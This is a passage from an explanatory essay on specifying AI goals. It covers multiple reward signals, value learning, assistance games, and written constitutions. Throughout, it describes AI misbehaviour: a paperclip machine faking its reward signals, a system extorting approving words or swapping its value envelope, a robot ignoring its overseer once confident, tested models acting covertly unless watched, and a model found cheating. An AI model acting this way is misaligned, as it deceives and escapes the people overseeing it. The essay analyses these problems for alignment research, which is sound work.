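If the machine's reward is the total of its signals, a photograph of paperclips is still an easy way to get reward, but if the reward is the lowest signal, the photograph earns nothing. Petersen suggests constraints of this general sort. For example, the machine might need to feel wire fairly constantly but see piles of paperclips only occasionally, and the reward for the twisting and cutting motion might always have to outweigh the rewards for images. It might also incur a penalty that grows exponentially when some signal stays too low for too long.

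With enough constraints, no system could calculate exactly which behaviour is best. Petersen compares the problem to planning the seating at a wedding. We can give every pair of guests a number for how well they get on, but even a supercomputer can't generally find the best plan in a reasonable time. He proposes that the system should look for coherence by adjusting its beliefs and goals until they conflict as little as possible. Any belief or goal can be revised. A person who sees a tiny flying elephant might distrust their eyes if they had taken a hallucinogen, but revise their view of what is possible if they were visiting a secret genetics laboratory.

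This difficulty is deliberate, because it gives the system a reason to investigate. If one thing underlies all the signals, learning about it is a good way to estimate the best behaviour. Petersen applies this to human happiness. Designers could reward a machine not only for smiles but also for laughter, people's own reports, contented sighs, an absence of coercion, certain brain scans and more, with constraints between them. The machine might then hypothesize that one mysterious phenomenon underlies most of these, and try to find out what it is.

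Petersen describes the proposal as the barest outline and offers no experiment. His best evidence is human evolution, in which several simple rewards together have kept people reproducing. He thinks the most obvious problem is that we don't know which simple values to use or how to mix them, so we would have to find out by trial and error. With a superintelligent system, he warns, we are unlikely to get another try after the first error. Designers could test mixtures on weaker systems, but a mixture that works on a system that can't fake its signals may not work on one that has discovered how to fake them all.

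A deeper objection is that the system may want only the bundle of signals. It could work out that real paperclips usually cause the image, the feel of wire and the sound to occur together, and value the paperclips only as a means to those three signals. Petersen's constraints would force it to form a theory about the common cause, but that theory would be a belief, which the system could use to produce convincing fakes. The case in the last row of the table earns the highest reward under either rule.

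Using several rewards makes cheating harder, but goals other than the intended one can still fit them all. This is still useful for a system that can't fake everything. It also makes the system more likely to spend its training actually producing paperclips, so training strengthens whatever habits and goals lead it to do that.

### Uncertainty about the goal

A system with a blended goal has to work out that goal for itself, but there is an old argument, which Petersen traces to Aristotle and David Hume, that nothing can learn its final values. Learning means correcting errors, and identifying an error requires a standard. If a system corrects a supposedly final goal by a further standard, then meeting that standard was its final goal all along, and the goal it corrected was only a means.

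Petersen argues that a system can learn a final goal by making it more specific. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say that he learned a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and changed his mind about what that involved. Petersen accepts either description, because in both Scrooge began with a goal vague enough to leave him something to discover.

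In Bostrom's example of such a goal, someone writes a description of some values on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope, and builds a system whose final goal is to realise those values. The system can investigate which values the paper probably describes. According to Bostrom, what it learns changes its beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. Petersen adds that the system would have little incentive to harm us while it investigates, because it would think it fairly likely that those values rule this out.

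Daniel Dewey proposed a way of building such a system in 2011. According to *Value learning*, an online introduction to the idea, he would give an agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of one, together with a probability for each that depends on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent then scores an outcome by its average value over the pool:

value of an outcome = P(U₁) × U₁(outcome) + P(U₂) × U₂(outcome) + …

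Here P(U₁) is the probability that U₁ is the right utility function, and U₁(outcome) is the score that function gives the outcome. Suppose the paperclip machine assigns an 80% probability to its goal being paperclips and a 20% probability to its goal being images. To keep the invented numbers simple, the best available result scores 1 under either function, and asking the designers first lowers the score by 0.01.

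| Action | If the goal is paperclips (80%) | If the goal is images (20%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bend wire | 1 | 0.01 | 0.802 |
| Tape up a photograph | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The machine asks before it does anything else. If it couldn't ask, it would bend wire, which is also what the designers want. But this behavior depends on how the designers scale the two utility functions. If the machine counted paperclips and images one by one, bending wire would be worth 100 and a photograph of 10,000 paperclips would be worth 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000. An unlikely utility function that assigns very large values can outweigh a likely one, and the designers can't learn what scale to use from evidence about which function is right.

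An AI system that is learning its values treats feedback differently from one that wants reward. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of an owner who calls some of a system's actions "friendly". A system that wants reward may care about hearing the word itself, but one that is learning its values uses the word as evidence of what those values are. Tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable.

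One reader in the same discussion objects that torturing the owner until they say "friendly" would also fit the training data. Another replies that this depends on whether the system thinks the word *makes* an action friendly or only reports that it is. Both are right. A system that treats the word as a report has no reason to extort it, but the system doesn't learn to treat it that way from its past experience of the word. Cohen's agent faced the same two hypotheses about the box and the camera.

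Designers could build the right hypothesis into the system. *Value learners and wireheading* discusses a drone that delivers sandwiches and judges each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. In this example, a fixed rule determines which actions and observations can change the utility function, so the drone can't switch to one that is easier to satisfy by interfering with its own hardware. This protection depends entirely on the rule, so the designers have to get it right.

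In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) uses "value selection" for a process in which an agent updates the values it will come to have. An agent that already prefers some results of this process may try to influence it. Petersen sees a pressure towards "thinkful wishing" here, since the agent's plans will look better if it comes to believe that its goal is easy to achieve.

Suppose the machine can ask either a careful manager or a distracted one who agrees with every suggestion. If it is trying to find out what the company had already decided, the distracted manager's agreement is no evidence. But if its goal is *whatever a manager says*, it should ask the distracted one and suggest images. The machine has this incentive only when the answer creates the goal, rather than reporting a fact that the machine can't alter.

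### Learning from people what they want

Assistance games replace the envelope with a person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what the person does, and the person can help with demonstrations or corrections.

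This gives the robot a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Going ahead has an expected value of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. Letting the person decide first has an expected value of 7 if the person blocks the action only when it is bad, and still 5.85 if the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

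The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99%, acting immediately is worth 9.75, while waiting for the same fallible person is worth about 8.9, so the robot would prefer to ignore the person. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but it may be 99% sure because it never considered the correct hypothesis. The method keeps a system cautious only while it is uncertain about its goal, so the designers need to be sure that the candidate goals include the right one.

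The robot in an assistance game has the definite final goal of increasing a particular quantity, but its designers must also define that quantity by deciding what counts as "what people want". This could mean what people choose, what they say, what they would say after long reflection, or what they find rewarding. Priya's three flights show how much these readings can differ. Behaviour alone can't determine what people want either, because any choice fits many combinations of wants and mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

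*Superintelligence 21* summarises several attempts in Bostrom's chapter to specify the quantity. Yudkowsky suggested having the system care about whatever concept people mean by a certain word. Paul Christiano suggested using what a particular simulated person would report after being given enormous computing power. The simulation would be the simplest system that matched detailed recordings of a real person. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" would have the system adopt the values of AI systems built elsewhere in the universe.

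Christiano also described a more modest alternative, an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. It doesn't pursue a goal through long plans. This replaces "what people want" with something narrower and perhaps easier to learn, but it also limits the agent to actions whose merits the overseer could recognise. If asked to play chess, the agent would choose the moves it expected the overseer to rate highest, which might not be the best ones.

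With each of these specifications, the question of content comes up again in a different place. For example, "the values described in the envelope" could mean the values on the paper Bostrom put there, or those on whatever paper is there when the system opens it. A system with the second goal has a reason to swap the paper for one with values that are easier to satisfy. Petersen points out more generally that Bostrom's design pushes much of the problem back a step, to specifying the criterion by which the system judges its utility functions. Bostrom himself calls the design "wildly computationally intractable".

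*Value learning* points out that this approach has the unusual advantage that it should work better as systems become more capable, because a system trying to learn what people value will use its abilities to find out. The entry adds that the method may not work at all until a system has roughly human-level ability. It also notes that human values can change and that a powerful system could change them. This is the distracted manager's problem on a larger scale, since a system aiming to satisfy whatever people happen to want could make its task much easier by persuading them to want less.

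### Values in ordinary language

Companies that build language models now rely heavily on written descriptions of how the models should behave. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone build biological weapons, but consists mostly of explanations. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude itself generates much of the training material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers that comply with it, and rankings of possible answers.

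OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024, puts more weight on who has authority over what. A user's instructions give way to those of the developer whose product the model is running in, and the developer's give way to OpenAI's. OpenAI has also described a training method called deliberative alignment, which goes roughly like this:

1. A model receives a request together with the written rules that apply to it, then reasons about the rules and answers.
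2. The company keeps good examples, removes the rules from the request, and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them.
3. In further training by reward, a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

A written reason can rule out candidate goals that examples leave open. Anthropic's constitution discusses a model that learns to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't serve the person. The worry is that the model might conclude it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. "Recommend help when it would be useful" and "recommend help so that nobody can blame you" may both fit all the examples, but a sentence of explanation distinguishes them. In the experiments with insecure code and cheating, a short description changed what models learned, which supports the idea that such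 sentences matter.

To find out whether a model has learned the purpose of a rule, we need cases where following the rule and serving its purpose require different actions. Suppose the paperclip factory has the rule "Never cover the camera", so that the camera's images show the real stock. A machine that follows only the wording could leave the camera uncovered and insert a false image into its feed. If a cleaner were about to use a spray that would ruin the lens, a machine that understood the purpose and acted on it would at least ask whether to cover the camera for a minute.

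Tests on new cases have given encouraging but incomplete results. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about a short set of principles against acting covertly. Across a wide range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Such a large drop would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised its examples. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be undergoing a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a different rule, "don't act covertly when someone may be checking", which the tests couldn't completely separate from the intended principle.

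The problem persists in later models. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in 2026, two years after OpenAI began publishing its Model Spec. A published document only states what the company wants, and the model's goal also depends on the rest of its training. If training scores answers by whether another model rates them as compliant, "comply with the constitution" and "look compliant to the scorer" may earn the same reward. This is the same choice between distal and proximal content as before, and writing the distal content down in English doesn't change how the reward works.

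### Does human language bring human concepts?

Written values help only if the system understands the words as people do. There are good reasons to expect a language model to do so. It has to track the distinctions people draw in order to predict what they write, and its training text includes the word "harm" alongside broken bones, libel, pollution and unkind remarks. Current models apply such words to unfamiliar cases in ways that people mostly recognise as correct. Children also learn much of their vocabulary from how others talk, without encountering most of the things it describes.

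Cappelen and Dever's warning that a system's words may not have their ordinary meaning applies here too. If GPT-3's sentences meant anything, they might have expressed constraints on how probable various things are, rather than claims that could be true or false. This is only a possibility, and it seems less likely than ordinary meaning for a model that people talk to all day. A smaller departure from ordinary meaning is more worrying, because it would be easy to miss.

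Cappelen and Dever describe contents that partly overlap, as when a painting and a description of it share some of what they represent. A system's content might include ours and add something, or it might be a cruder version of ours. Suppose a system's concept of harm covered injury, loss and distress but not having someone else quietly make all your decisions. Its answers would match ours in almost every conversation about harm. The difference would matter most if the system became capable enough to run people's lives, which is also when its designers would be relying most on the word "harm".

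Explaining the reasons for a value again gives some protection. A constitution that says only "avoid harm" relies on one word, while one that explains why people object to being managed gives the system several ways to work out what its concept of harm is missing. The added sentences make the system's goal more definite, much as added senses do for Dennett's enriched thermostat. Two concepts of harm may both cover injury but differ on autonomy, consent or dignity, so fewer substitutes for the intended concept will fit a long document that connects all of these.

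A system could have exactly our concept of harm and still not try to avoid it, as the con artist example showed. Training on human language probably gives a model concepts close to ours. This lets it represent the intended goal, but later training still has to make the model pursue that goal.

### Unknown goals and indefinite goals

The four proposals have different effects depending on whether a system already has a definite but unknown goal or has no goal definite enough to be known.

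| Proposal | If there is a fact that nobody knows | If there is no fact yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More senses and flexible behaviour | The goal shows itself in more situations | One content may come to fit best, though not necessarily the intended one |
| Several rewards | Further training may weaken a goal that depends on one signal | The goal may settle on the common cause, or on the bundle |
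| Uncertainty about the goal | The system can find out what people want | There is no answer to find, and asking may create one |
| Written values | The text can state a difference that training never displayed | The authors can decide the open cases |

Dennett gives an example of a word that gains a definite meaning. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes, which is always methane. Visitors then show the people some acetylene, and they call it "glug" too. Nothing in their past use of the word or their present dispositions settles whether it means methane or any hydrocarbon gas, so Dennett holds that there is no fact about whether they made a mistake. If the visitors teach them chemistry, they will have to start meaning one or the other, but the lesson won't reveal which they meant before.

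Designers who improve the paperclip machine may be in the visitors' position. If its goal was still open between paperclips and images, adding scales and a microphone could help settle it on paperclips. But if its goal was already images, the same equipment might only give it two more signals to manage. Its behaviour in the factory could look equally good in both cases. It is therefore worth testing the machine with tape before improving it as well as afterwards, because only the earlier test gives evidence about its original goal.

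When a system learns its goal from people, the goal may be indefinite because the people's own wishes are. If Priya has never considered whether saving £15 is worth two more hours at the airport, the way an assistant asks her may determine her answer. The assistant can't avoid this by getting better at inferring her wishes. An instruction to "do what she wants" doesn't specify how the assistant may raise such questions, so the designers need a separate rule for that.

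Writing values down is the most direct way to settle open cases, because the writers can decide them. If nobody has settled whether a wire sculpture of a paperclip counts as a paperclip, the company can add a sentence saying that it doesn't. This settles what the company intends, and it takes far less work than adding sensors or redesigning the rewards. Whether it also changes the machine's goal depends on how closely training has tied that goal to the text.
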